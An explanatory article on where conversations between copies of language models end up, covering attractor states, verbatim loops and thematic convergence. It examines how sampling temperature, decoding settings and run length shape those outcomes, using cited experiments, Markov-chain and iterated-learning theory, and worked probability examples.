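# How sampling temperature, decoding settings and conversation length affect where model-to-model dialogues end up

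## Dialogues between models and the settings that shape them

A self-dialogue is a conversation between copies of one language model, or between different models, with no human participant and no assigned task. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, normally answer people, but in a self-dialogue they answer each other. These conversations often narrow over time to a few subjects, a single tone or the same repeated sentences. Researchers call a pattern that dialogues tend to enter from different starting points and then stay in an "attractor state", a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. The narrowing depends partly on the model and partly on the experimenter's choices, which are sometimes made without noticing.

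A conversation about climbing shows both influences. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a researcher writing as aryaj, with Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, connected two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and told them to talk about climbing. The first copy asked which kind of climbing the other did, at what level and with what goal, and offered to tailor its advice. The second replied that it did not climb, and offered to tailor a plan if the first would answer the same three questions. Some turns later, the two copies were analysing why a climb with a given difficulty grade feels easier in one gym than in another. They split the disagreement into calibration, style and rules, and drafted scripts for calming the argument. Then they polished a one-sentence explanation for strangers and began repeating it to each other unchanged. By the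 end, every message consisted of the same two lines, "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale."

The climbing run's shift from chat to procedure is an example of thematic convergence, in which one or many dialogues narrow to the same subjects or stance, whatever the wording. The run ended in a verbatim loop, in which the models repeat the same or nearly the same text. GPT-5.2 made a similar shift to procedure in the post's main experiment, where the prompts named no topic. In one of those runs, the copies were revising the third version of a "Growth Contract", a template for career projects, and asking each other for a job title that neither had.

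A fixed theme and repeated wording can occur separately. The LessWrong post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and another model, Kimi K2, escalating a single theme, consciousness and cosmic humour, in language that kept changing and grew more ornate. By contrast, some versions of OLMo, an open model family in the attractor post, locked into word-for-word loops, although their separate runs had no common subject.

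The post's main experiment ran each model for 30 turns (a turn is one message by one model) from five opening prompts, all variations on "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want." The end patterns were roughly consistent across the five prompts. Some readers objected that the prompts share a free-spirited tone that could invite spiritual talk. The climbing run partly addresses this objection, since it began from a concrete subject and still drifted into procedure.

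A further variation separates the theme from the loop more clearly. The researchers wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that forbade GPT-5.2's habitual frameworks, version numbers and decision trees. In a conversation with an open-ended start, the copies still built a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When the researchers combined the prohibition with the climbing topic, three runs stayed on climbing, and late in the conversation the copies were still tracing how one small slip on the wall sets off the next. The causal, diagnostic manner survived, but the looping exchange about gym grades did not come back. This handful of transcripts shows that the theme can persist without the loop, but it is too small to establish how often that happens.

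### From one token to a conversation

Models read and write tokens, short pieces of text: a common word is often one token, a rare word several. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Different gym, different", the token "scale" might receive a high probability, "rules" a lower one and "octopus" almost none. The software around the model then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The cycle repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the message, or until the message reaches a length limit. In symbols, the model supplies

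P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

the probability of the next token xₙ given all the tokens before it. In a self-dialogue most of what stands to the right of the bar is text that the models themselves wrote. A phrase that has already appeared ten times is part of the evidence for what comes next, and this is how a repetition can feed itself.

The text to the right of the bar has a maximum length, the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory" that holds all the text the model can refer to when writing a reply, including the reply itself, and distinguishes it from the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* gives that model's limit as 400,000 tokens. A dialogue of 60 messages at 400 tokens each comes to 24,000 tokens, or 6% of that limit. So in a run of ordinary length, the context includes the whole dialogue unless the experimenter removes something.

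Chat models expect their input in a particular form, with a system prompt first and then messages that alternate between a "user" and an "assistant". A self-dialogue has to fit two assistants into that form. Henry Zhang, who credits the attractor post as his inspiration, did it in about 300 lines of code, which Zhang's *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes. The core works like this:

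1. The program gives both copies the same system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and sends "Hello there" to copy A as a user message.
2. It stores A's reply in A's history as an assistant message, and in B's history as a user message.
3. It stores B's reply in B's history as an assistant message, and sends it to A as the next user message.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until somebody stops it.

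Each copy has its own record of the conversation, in which it is the assistant and the other copy is the human. Nothing in the prompt corrects this, and these assigned roles shaped what the dialogues were about. Zhang's runs, all with Claude models, opened with a dispute over which copy was really Claude. In one run, a copy of Sonnet 4.0 gave in after two exchanges and wrote as a human user for the rest of the conversation, asking for productivity tips. When two copies of Sonnet 4.5 talked, neither gave in. Copies of Opus 4.6 concluded within a few turns that they were probably two AIs and started addressing whoever had set up the experiment. The two GPT-5.2 copies that offered each other climbing advice were mildly confused in the same way.

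An experimenter can remove the confusion by telling the models what is going on. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave both speakers the same framing prompt, which told each that it was an AI agent in dialogue with another and free to explore any topic, and started the conversation with "Hello!". But the framing carries suggestions of its own. In a survey of the models' beliefs about the world, scores were higher with the framing prompt alone than with a one-sentence identity prompt, and higher still with the full dialogue, so part of the shift was present before any conversation.

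### What the experimenter fixes

Beyond the prompts, every self-dialogue runs under at least six further settings.

| Setting | What it fixes | How it could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A number that sharpens the next-token probabilities (below 1) or flattens them (above 1) | A low value favours the likeliest continuation and so can hold a loop in place, while a high one lets in unlikely tokens that may break the loop or the sense of the text. |
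| Token-cutting rules | Which tokens are eligible at all; nucleus sampling (top-p), for example, draws only from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | Cutting the rare tokens also cuts the odd word that might have turned the conversation to a new subject. |
| Message length cap | The most tokens that one message may contain | A tight cap can stop a message in mid-sentence, so that the other model answers a fragment. |
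| Number of turns | When the run stops | A run of 20 turns misses a loop that would have begun at turn 25. |
| History kept | How much of the earlier conversation goes back into the context window | A model without the early messages cannot return to them, and has less repetition in front of it to copy. |
| Ending | Whether a model may close the conversation | Without an exit, a goodbye calls for an answer, and the farewells can continue to the last turn. |

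Some settings affect how researchers word their prompts. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) instructed their models to give their own opinion rather than complete the other speaker's unfinished thought. Because a language model is a program for continuing text, it tends to finish a message that breaks off.

In some runs, Zhang gave the models tools for ending the conversation but attached a prohibition or an alarming consequence to each. One tool's description warned that real puppies would die. No model used the tools, except for a single call to an "emergency shutdown" by Sonnet 4.0. Zhang also had the impression that the conversations fell into their repeating patterns sooner when the tools were present. This is an informal observation from a weekend of experiments, but it suggests that a description of a setup should include even the tools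 the models didn't use.

If an experimenter doesn't choose these settings, the provider's defaults apply. AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default temperature of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. Lopez-Sola and colleagues generated their dialogues at each provider's defaults, with 60 messages per run, 30 from each speaker. They set no limit on message length except on Anthropic's own interface, where they capped each message at 400 tokens. A difference between a Claude dialogue and a Gemini dialogue in their data may therefore come partly from message length and the providers' defaults, as well as from the models.

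Some models restrict or block changes to sampling settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model accepts temperature and top-p only when its reasoning effort, the amount of hidden working it does before replying, is set to "none", the default. At any other level, a request that includes these settings fails. Temperature experiments on GPT-5.2 therefore test it without reasoning, and the results may not carry over to the same model with reasoning switched on. Newer models can be stricter. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that setting temperature, top-p or top-k (which keeps only the k likeliest tokens) can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Lopez-Sola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not accept a temperature setting. Outsiders cannot vary the sampling settings of models like these and, in many cases, cannot find out what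 they are. Most of what experiments can establish about temperature will therefore come from open models and older ones.

### Whether a dialogue converges, and where it ends up

Whether a dialogue converges is a separate question from where it ends up. A dialogue converges if its later messages cover less ground than its earlier ones, or if separate runs come to resemble each other. Where it ends up is the subject or style it settles into, such as engineering or spiritual language. A setting could affect one without the other. For example, a higher temperature might only delay a loop, while a new opening prompt might change only its subject.

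Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied convergence in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They let three copies of a model interact for 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or goal, which makes about 3,000 turns if each copy speaks once a round. They did this three times for each of five models. They tracked the text's meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. Text from the last 500 rounds had an average cosine distance of 0.192 from the first ten rounds, where 0 would mean no change of direction. The vocabulary kept growing. In a separate comparison, human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely by 0.140 on the same kind of measure.

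The dialogues thus converged in theme on a large scale but did not generally loop word for word, and the figures don't show which themes they converged on. The measure would also score a run as diverse if it left its first subject and then repeated one sentence forever, because it would have ended far from where it began. Kong and colleagues therefore also tracked the variety of meanings within each stretch of conversation, which fell as well, though only slightly.

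Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked which dialogues reach "spiritual bliss", the drift into gratitude and meditative language that Anthropic first reported for Claude Opus 4. A judge model placed each stretch of dialogue on a scale of six phases, the last two of which count as bliss. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss before the conversation was half over and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in the earlier phases. But because the scale measures only progress towards bliss, a dialogue that had settled firmly into some other pattern would look like one that had not yet reached bliss.

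Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one copy of a model arguing for and another against. These are not strictly self-dialogues, but a control with neutral roles gave similar results. The final messages grouped by model, whatever the topic, and repeated runs ended in comparable regions. How cleanly the groups separate is less certain than the paper suggests. Its main separation score exceeds 1 for every model, but the formula cannot give less than 1, because the distance it uses already includes the model's own spread. A companion score without that term falls below 1 for four of the eight models. For each of those four, the nearest other model's final messages are closer, on average, to the centre of the model's group than its own messages are.

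Debates on different topics became more similar between the first turn and the last for only three of the eight models: Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. For the other five, including both Claude models, they became less similar. A model can evidently end its conversations in a recognisable way even when they stay on different topics.

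## How temperature acts on one token and on a long conversation

Temperature takes effect just before the software draws a token. A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score sᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + …],

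where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum in brackets runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose after "Different gym, different" the model could choose among only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the formula doubles every score before taking the exponential, and at T = 2 it halves them.

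| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "scale" | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| "rules" | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| "octopus" | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. The odds of token i against token j are exp((sᵢ − sⱼ)/T), which is the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. Halving the temperature therefore squares the odds, and doubling it takes their square root. The odds of "scale" against "octopus" are 7.4 to 1 at T = 1, 55 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 2.7 to 1 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

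These differences compound over a message. If the same three scores came up at twenty positions in a row, the chance of never sampling "octopus" would be 73% at T = 0.5, 15% at T = 1 and under 2% at T = 2.

Temperature has a larger effect on a vocabulary of realistic size than on one of three tokens. Suppose that one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 fits and every other token scores 15 points lower. The unsuitable tokens together have a 3% chance of being drawn at T = 1, but a 98% chance at T = 2, because the small increases in their individual probabilities add up. Experimenters therefore often combine a high temperature with nucleus sampling, which removes the unlikely tokens before the draw.

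### The dialogue as a chain of contexts

Theorists extend the analysis from one token to a whole conversation by using a Markov chain, a process that moves between states and whose next move depends only on its current state. A dialogue fits this description if the state is everything in the context window, but not if it is only the latest message, because the models also read the earlier ones.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) works this idea out for any model with a limited context window. Each step appends one token to the context and, once the window is full, deletes the oldest one. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens, the number of possible contexts is finite, on the order of V to the power K. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and the 400,000-token window of GPT-5.2, that number has about two million digits.

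At temperature zero, each context has exactly one successor. Because there are finitely many contexts, a dialogue that runs long enough must return to an earlier one and then repeat the same cycle forever. This argument assumes that the software always computes the same scores from the same text, and it puts no useful limit on how long the cycle is or when it begins. Until the window is full, each context is longer than the one before, so none can recur. The argument therefore doesn't explain why a greedy dialogue starts repeating itself after 25 turns. That early repetition comes from the model's own tendency to copy.

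At any temperature above zero, with no tokens cut, every token keeps some probability. Any full window of text can then follow any other within K steps, however unlikely the route. Zekri and colleagues proved that such a chain has a single long-run distribution, called its stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each context. The chain approaches this distribution from every opening prompt. (In practice, chat software usually keeps the system prompt in place when it deletes old messages. In that case each system prompt has a long-run distribution of its own.)

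The proof comes with a guarantee about speed. After n tokens, the probability of being in any particular context differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows of text written so far, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. A low temperature makes unlikely tokens even less likely, so it shrinks ε and weakens the guarantee.

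Zekri and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny model that had two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. They trained it on a string of 40 digits and then computed all its transition probabilities at several temperatures. The chain reached its long-run distribution in 300 steps at T = 1 and in 30 steps at T = 2. At T = 0.2, it still had not done so after a million steps.

For a chatbot, the guarantee is mathematically sound but too weak to be useful. The number of contexts reachable in K steps has two million digits, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest probability is at most one divided by that number. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not establish that models with larger windows converge more slowly, although Zekri and colleagues read it that way. An ordinary run fills only a small part of GPT-5.2's window, so it ends long before the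 theorem's long-run result applies.

What a run of ordinary length can show is whether the text gets stuck in one region for a long time. Physicists call such a state metastable: the system could leave, but it rarely does. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied metastability in models such as BERT, which fill in a blanked-out word from the words on both sides of it. Their program picked a random position in a text, blanked it, let the model draw a replacement, and repeated this thousands of times. They proved that low temperature can make escape extremely rare. If, at every position where a change would take the text out of a region, the current token outscores the alternatives by at least Δ, then the chance of leaving in one step is at most

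V × exp(−Δ/T).

Halving the temperature doubles the exponent, which squares the exponential factor. With Δ = 20, the factor falls from about 2 in a billion at T = 1 to about 4 in a billion billion at T = 0.5.

In experiments by Sana and colleagues, the text stayed in one region of meaning for hundreds or thousands of steps before it moved on. One chain began with a night train in the mountains and ended as a crime report from Greenville. They also ran pairs of chains that started from unrelated passages but shared the same random draws, and checked when the two texts became identical. Below a temperature of roughly 1.5 to 2, the texts generally did not become identical within 10,000 steps, and longer texts needed higher temperatures to do so.

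In the BERT experiments, the simplest trap was any 100-token text with at least 90 exclamation marks. At the edge of this region, the next step was expected to add exclamation marks at both T = 0.5 and T = 1, which pulled the text further in. The trap resembles a verbatim loop, in which repeated text makes more repetition likely. But the process can rewrite any word, while a dialogue can only add to what is already there, so the temperatures at which BERT gets stuck don't carry over to chat models.

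### Two themes at three temperatures

The effect of temperature on long stays is easy to calculate in a chain with only two states. Suppose a dialogue is always on theme A or theme B, and at T = 1 it leaves A with probability 0.1 per turn and B with probability 0.4. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), a study of how languages change as people pass them on, gives the formulas for such a chain. A's long-run share of turns is the chance of leaving B divided by the sum of the two leaving chances: 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 80%. The average length of a stay is one divided by the chance of leaving, or 10 turns for A and 2.5 for B.

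Suppose that temperature acted on the choice between staying and leaving just as it acts on the choice between two tokens. At T = 1, the odds of staying on A are 9 to 1. At T = 0.5, they would be 81 to 1, so the dialogue would leave A once in 82 turns. The odds of staying on B, which are 1.5 to 1 at T = 1, would rise to 2.25 to 1. At T = 2, both odds would shrink to the square roots of their values at T = 1.

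| Temperature | Chance of leaving A | Chance of leaving B | A's long-run share | Mean stay on A | Mean stay on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 30.8% | 96% | 82 turns | 3.3 turns |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 80% | 10 turns | 2.5 turns |
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 64% | 4 turns | 2.2 turns |

Lowering the temperature from T = 2 to T = 0.5 increases A's share by half but makes its mean stay twenty times as long. Of 30-turn runs that began on A, 70% would stay on it throughout at T = 0.5, compared with about 5% at T = 1. At the lower temperature, A would look permanent in most runs of this length, although the dialogue does eventually leave it.

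Each turn multiplies the influence of the starting theme by 1 minus the sum of the two leaving chances, a factor that Griffiths and Kalish call the second eigenvalue. At T = 1 this factor is 0.5, so after seven turns the starting theme changes the chance of being on either theme by less than one percentage point. At T = 0.5 this takes 12 turns. That is far less than the 82-turn stay on A, because a dialogue that starts on B soon moves to A and joins those that started there.

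At temperatures close to zero, the long-run share becomes misleading. At T = 0.1 the chain would spend almost all of its time on A in the long run, but a dialogue that started on B would need about 59 turns to leave it. At exactly zero it would never leave, because greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, and staying on B is more likely than leaving. Both themes would then be what Griffiths and Kalish call sinks, states that a chain enters and never leaves, and the opening alone would determine where the dialogue ends up.

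### Why a theme may not follow the formula

Markov chains with a few states can describe some conversations well. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted one to the way models change their answers to mathematics questions over several turns. At turn 10, the chain's predicted accuracy was off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1 nano and by 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) estimates how quickly the effect of the starting state fades in such chains. Most combinations of model and dataset came within 0.01 of their long-run distribution only after ten rounds. These conversations were built from questions and were not self-dialogues, and a good fit at one temperature is little evidence of how the chain would change at another.

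The toy calculation applied temperature to themes, but real software applies it to tokens, and many different wordings can carry the same theme. Suppose a copy of GPT-5.2 can open its next message with the stock line about grades, with probability 0.4, or with one of six new subjects, with probability 0.1 each, so the chance of a new subject is 60%. If each opening begins with a different token, T = 0.5 squares the seven probabilities separately. The stock line gets a weight of 0.16 and the six alternatives get 0.01 each, or 0.06 together, so the chance of a new subject falls to 27%. If temperature acted on themes instead, that chance would rise to 69%. Low temperature can therefore favour a theme with one fixed wording over a more likely theme with many wordings, which would encourage verbatim loops in particular.

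The bias can also go the other way when the wordings share their first token and differ later. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example using two-token texts made of the letters a and b. The text "ab" has probability 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" never occurs. (These add up to 0.9, but only the ratios matter.) At T = 0.5, the software compares 0.40² = 0.16 for starting with "a" and (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25 for starting with "b", so it favours "b" even though the most likely text starts with "a". If the software could sharpen complete texts instead, it would square each text's probability before adding, which would reduce the weight for "b" to 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 and favour "a".

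*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) points out that temperature rescales each next-token choice without regard to how that choice affects the tokens after it. Lowering the temperature is therefore different from sharpening the probabilities of complete texts, though Karan and Du call it a common misconception that the two are the same. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers beginning with a token whose continuations are all uncertain get a probability of 0.308 at T = 0.5, but 0.213 when the sharpening applies to complete answers.

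A 400-token message contains both kinds of branching hundreds of times. The effect of temperature on a theme therefore depends on where in the message the competing wordings diverge, and the theme's overall probability isn't enough to predict it. The toy chain also assumes that the chance of leaving a theme stays constant, but in a real dialogue it probably falls as the theme fills more of the context. The 96% and 64% in the table are therefore rough expectations for experiments to test.

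### Learners who sample and learners who pick the likeliest

Researchers studying human language found a related result about repeated transmission well before chatbots existed. In iterated learning, a learner hears some utterances, infers which language produced them, and speaks that language to the next learner, who does the same. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that each learner reasons by Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each language before hearing anything, and combines it with what it hears to get a posterior, the updated probabilities.

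The outcome depends on how learners choose a language from the posterior. Some may sample, so that they choose a language with a posterior of 70% 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that after many generations of such learners, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. The influence of the first utterances fades because they enter the chain only once, while the prior acts in every generation. The proof requires every language to remain reachable from every other, just as the Markov-chain argument requires every token to remain possible.

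Learners who always pick the language with the highest posterior probability exaggerate their prior. Griffiths and Kalish worked through a case with two languages. If the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language 60%, then learners who sample from the posterior end up speaking the first language 60% of the time. The formula for learners who pick the most likely language gives 95%, because half of the utterances fit both languages equally well and these learners choose the first language in every such case. The result would be 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, so it shows which language the learners prefer but not how strongly.

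*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives a larger example. Each language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, and is fully regular if all four meanings are in the same class. The prior favoured any one fully regular language over any one fully irregular language by only 1.7 to 1. The four fully regular languages, out of 256 possible languages, had a combined prior probability of 2.3%. When each learner saw ten examples and picked the most probable language, these four made up 58% of the languages chosen in the long run. With three examples they made up 84%, because learners with less evidence rely more on the prior.

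A model at T = 1 samples from its own probabilities, and a model near T = 0 picks the most likely option. If dialogues behave like the toy chain, low temperature should turn a model's mild preferences into near-certainties, much as A's share in the chain rose from 80% to 96%.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran iterated learning on GPT-4 at temperature 1, with 100 chains of 12 rounds. In one task, the model saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. The program used that prediction to generate the next ten flips. The predictions drifted towards 0% or 100% heads, and Zhu and Griffiths took this to be the model's prior, partly because people in similar experiments drift the same way.

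*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) gives a simpler explanation. A model that repeats the proportion it has just seen will also end at an extreme. Sooner or later ten flips come up all heads or all tails, the model predicts the same for every later flip, and nothing can change after that. The share of chains that end at all heads would then equal the starting proportion, whereas the results of a chain that samples from the posterior would eventually stop depending on where it started. Cui and Yu varied the start, again at temperature 1. GPT-4o mini's results followed the starting proportion, as the simpler explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% heads from every start. On another task, guessing a man's lifespan from his age, none of the models' final results depended on the start. So a temperature of 1 does not guarantee that a model behaves like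 a sampler. Its token probabilities may already be so lopsided that it gives practically the same answer every time, and the same model can behave differently on another task.

Among experiments with fixed models, the closest match to iterated learning is a chain in which each model receives only the previous model's text. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) set up these chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They found that texts can drift towards attractor states even when the bias in a single step is negligible, and that the attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length.

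A self-dialogue usually keeps its history, which breaks the parallel with a chain of learners without memory. An ideal Bayesian model that read the whole transcript, inferred the theme and sampled its next message at T = 1 would produce transcripts distributed as if someone had drawn one theme from the prior at the start and kept to it. If the prior gave A 80%, eight runs in ten would settle on A and two on B, and none would later switch for good. In the chain without memory, every run would move back and forth between the themes and spend 80% of its time on A. Real models are not ideal Bayesians, but the comparison shows that memory alone can lock a dialogue into its early theme, even at T = 1. It also shows that one long run cannot reveal the prior of a model that remembers everything.

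The theorem also assumes that all learners have the same prior, which is reasonable for two copies of a model but not for a dialogue between Claude and Gemini. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a study of language change in simulated communities, cites earlier work in which learners with different biases alternated in one chain and the stronger bias eventually dominated.

Researchers have also applied iterated learning to models that train on their own output. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had Llama 2 and Mistral write 50,000 passages per generation and retrained the original model on them, repeating this ten times. They describe the link to iterated learning as a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence. In their experiment, a rare construction that drops out of the passages is missing from the next generation's training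 data, so the loss can last. In a self-dialogue, however, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change, so a word that disappears from one run is as likely as before at the start of the next.

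## What experiments found when they changed the temperature

The two-theme chain predicts that a low temperature keeps a dialogue on one theme for longer and that a high one lets it move. Kong and colleagues, whose 1,000-round dialogues narrowed in meaning while their vocabulary grew, ran the most direct experiment on this question. They ran shorter dialogues at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2. The dialogues generally moved furthest from their starting points at the middle temperatures. At T = 2 the vocabulary was many times larger than at T = 0, but the measured variety of meaning almost disappeared.

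### Five temperatures in one experiment

Each of the three copies of a model gets a name and a short prompt, which tells it that it exists "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and can take any action, alone or with others. In each round the copies act in a random order. A separate referee model, which always runs without random sampling, checks whether each message addresses the other copies. If it does, the software passes it on, and the other two copies write reactions. The copies see recent messages and some older ones that the software retrieves, and no message can exceed 200 tokens.

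The temperature runs lasted 200 rounds. Kong and colleagues used four models (Phi-4, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna) and made three runs of each model at each temperature, with 0.9 as the default. They cut every run into 20 blocks of ten rounds and computed an embedding for each block. If eₜ is the embedding of block t, then

within-run diversity at block t = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁),

which is the cosine distance between that block and the first one. Cross-run diversity is the average cosine distance between blocks with the same number in different runs. For scale, when Kong and colleagues sorted the blocks of their long runs into clusters by meaning, the centres of a model's clusters lay about 0.16 apart on average.

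| | Phi-4, T = 0 | Phi-4, T = 2 | GPT-4-mini, T = 0 | GPT-4-mini, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run diversity | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Cross-run diversity | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Vocabulary, relative to T = 0 | 1 | about 36 | 1 | about 21 |

Between these extremes, diversity within a run roughly followed an inverted U. Kong and colleagues suggest that a moderate temperature adds some variation but keeps the text coherent enough for a new subject to develop over several messages. They offer this as a description of the pattern, not an established mechanism.

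The rise from T = 0 to the middle temperatures fits the chain's prediction, since a greedy dialogue has fewer ways out of its current theme. But no temperature statistically significantly increased either kind of diversity over the default of 0.9 after Kong and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

Three runs per condition give a rough estimate. In a separate check at the default settings, Kong and colleagues made six runs per model and calculated how the uncertainty would shrink as runs were added. The standard error of cross-run diversity was 0.108 for Phi-4 and 0.046 for GPT-4-mini with three runs, and 0.033 and 0.028 with six. Phi-4's fall from 0.45 to 0.02 is about four times its three-run standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a difference of 0.1 between two neighbouring temperatures could easily be noise for Phi-4.

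The error bars in the temperature plots make the averages look more certain than they are. They treat the 60 blocks from three runs as 60 independent observations, but blocks from the same run tend to resemble each other. If the blocks within each run were identical, the bars would be too short by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. The significance tests avoid this problem by grouping the blocks by run.

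### Why runs still differ at temperature zero

Phi-4 produced different text across three runs of the same experiment even at T = 0, where greedy decoding might be expected to give the same text each time. Its cross-run diversity was 0.45. For both Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini, cross-run diversity was higher at T = 0 than at some of the other temperatures.

Kong and colleagues attribute this to the names. Each run gives the three copies new names and identifiers, which appear in the context and which the copies use to address each other. A different name can change an early message, and every later message builds on that change. The speaking order probably also adds variation, because it is random in every round at any temperature.

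At T = 0, Phi-4's runs may have behaved like the two-theme chain, with each set of names leading to a different subject and greedy decoding keeping the run on it. At T = 0.9, separate runs could move among the same subjects and so resemble each other more. This would explain the high cross-run diversity at T = 0, but three runs are too few to confirm it.

Runs with identical inputs can also diverge, because the software does not always compute exactly the same scores from the same text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated attempts by AI agents at the same programming tasks. With DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first token that differed between two attempts was 5 at T = 1 and 56 at T = 0. With Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at the default temperature of 0.6 and 32 at T = 0. On one task, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at T = 0 developed different solutions after agreeing for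 93 tokens, which is shorter than some single messages in a dialogue.

Repeated greedy runs sometimes match. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), pairs of small models interacted strategically at T = 0, with 100 simulations per condition. Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B followed identical trajectories in most conditions. This may be partly because the trajectories record strategic choices rather than full transcripts, and messages with different wording can lead to the same choice.

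Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much lowering the temperature helps make a conversation repeatable. One model played a user with a task, such as writing code, and another played the assistant. In some simulations the user gave the whole task in one message, and in others it revealed the task piece by piece over several turns. The researchers measured unreliability as the gap, in points out of 100, between a good run of each task (the 90th percentile of scores) and a bad one (the 10th percentile).

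| How the assistant received the task | GPT-4o-mini, T = 1 | GPT-4o-mini, T = 0 | GPT-4o, T = 1 | GPT-4o, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| In pieces, from a user model at T = 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| In pieces, from a user model at T = 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Greedy decoding removed most of the gap when the model received the whole task in one message, but it helped much less over several turns. Laban and colleagues conclude that lowering the assistant's temperature is ineffective in the multi-turn setting. Lowering both models' temperatures together worked slightly better, reducing the gap from 49.8 to 30.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.0 to 29.7 for GPT-4o. The remaining gap of about 30 points was still larger than either model's gap at T = 1 when it received the task in one message. Laban and colleagues attribute this to early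 one-token differences, which can cascade through later turns.

These conversations had a task and a correct answer, so the figures measure the quality of the result, not its theme. For self-dialogues, this means that a single run at T = 0 is still one sample among many. A researcher who uses greedy decoding to find "the" end state of a model may be recording the effect of a name.

### What near-zero diversity means at temperature 2

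The transcripts suggest that the results at T = 2 reflect a breakdown of the text, rather than very random sampling driving all dialogues to the same theme. Kong and colleagues print a message that Phi-4 wrote in round 2 of a run, which is a string of unrelated word fragments, proper names and bits of computer code. A message by GPT-4-mini from round 107 mixes words from several languages and scripts. DeepSeek-V3 was still producing something like sentences in round 187, but they were barely intelligible. Such a breakdown is expected at T = 2, given the earlier example with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

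Phi-4's text had broken down by round 2, which affects how the within-run figure should be read. The measure compares each block with the first ten rounds. If those rounds are already noise, the dialogue had no theme to leave or return to, and a low score means only that later noise resembles earlier noise.

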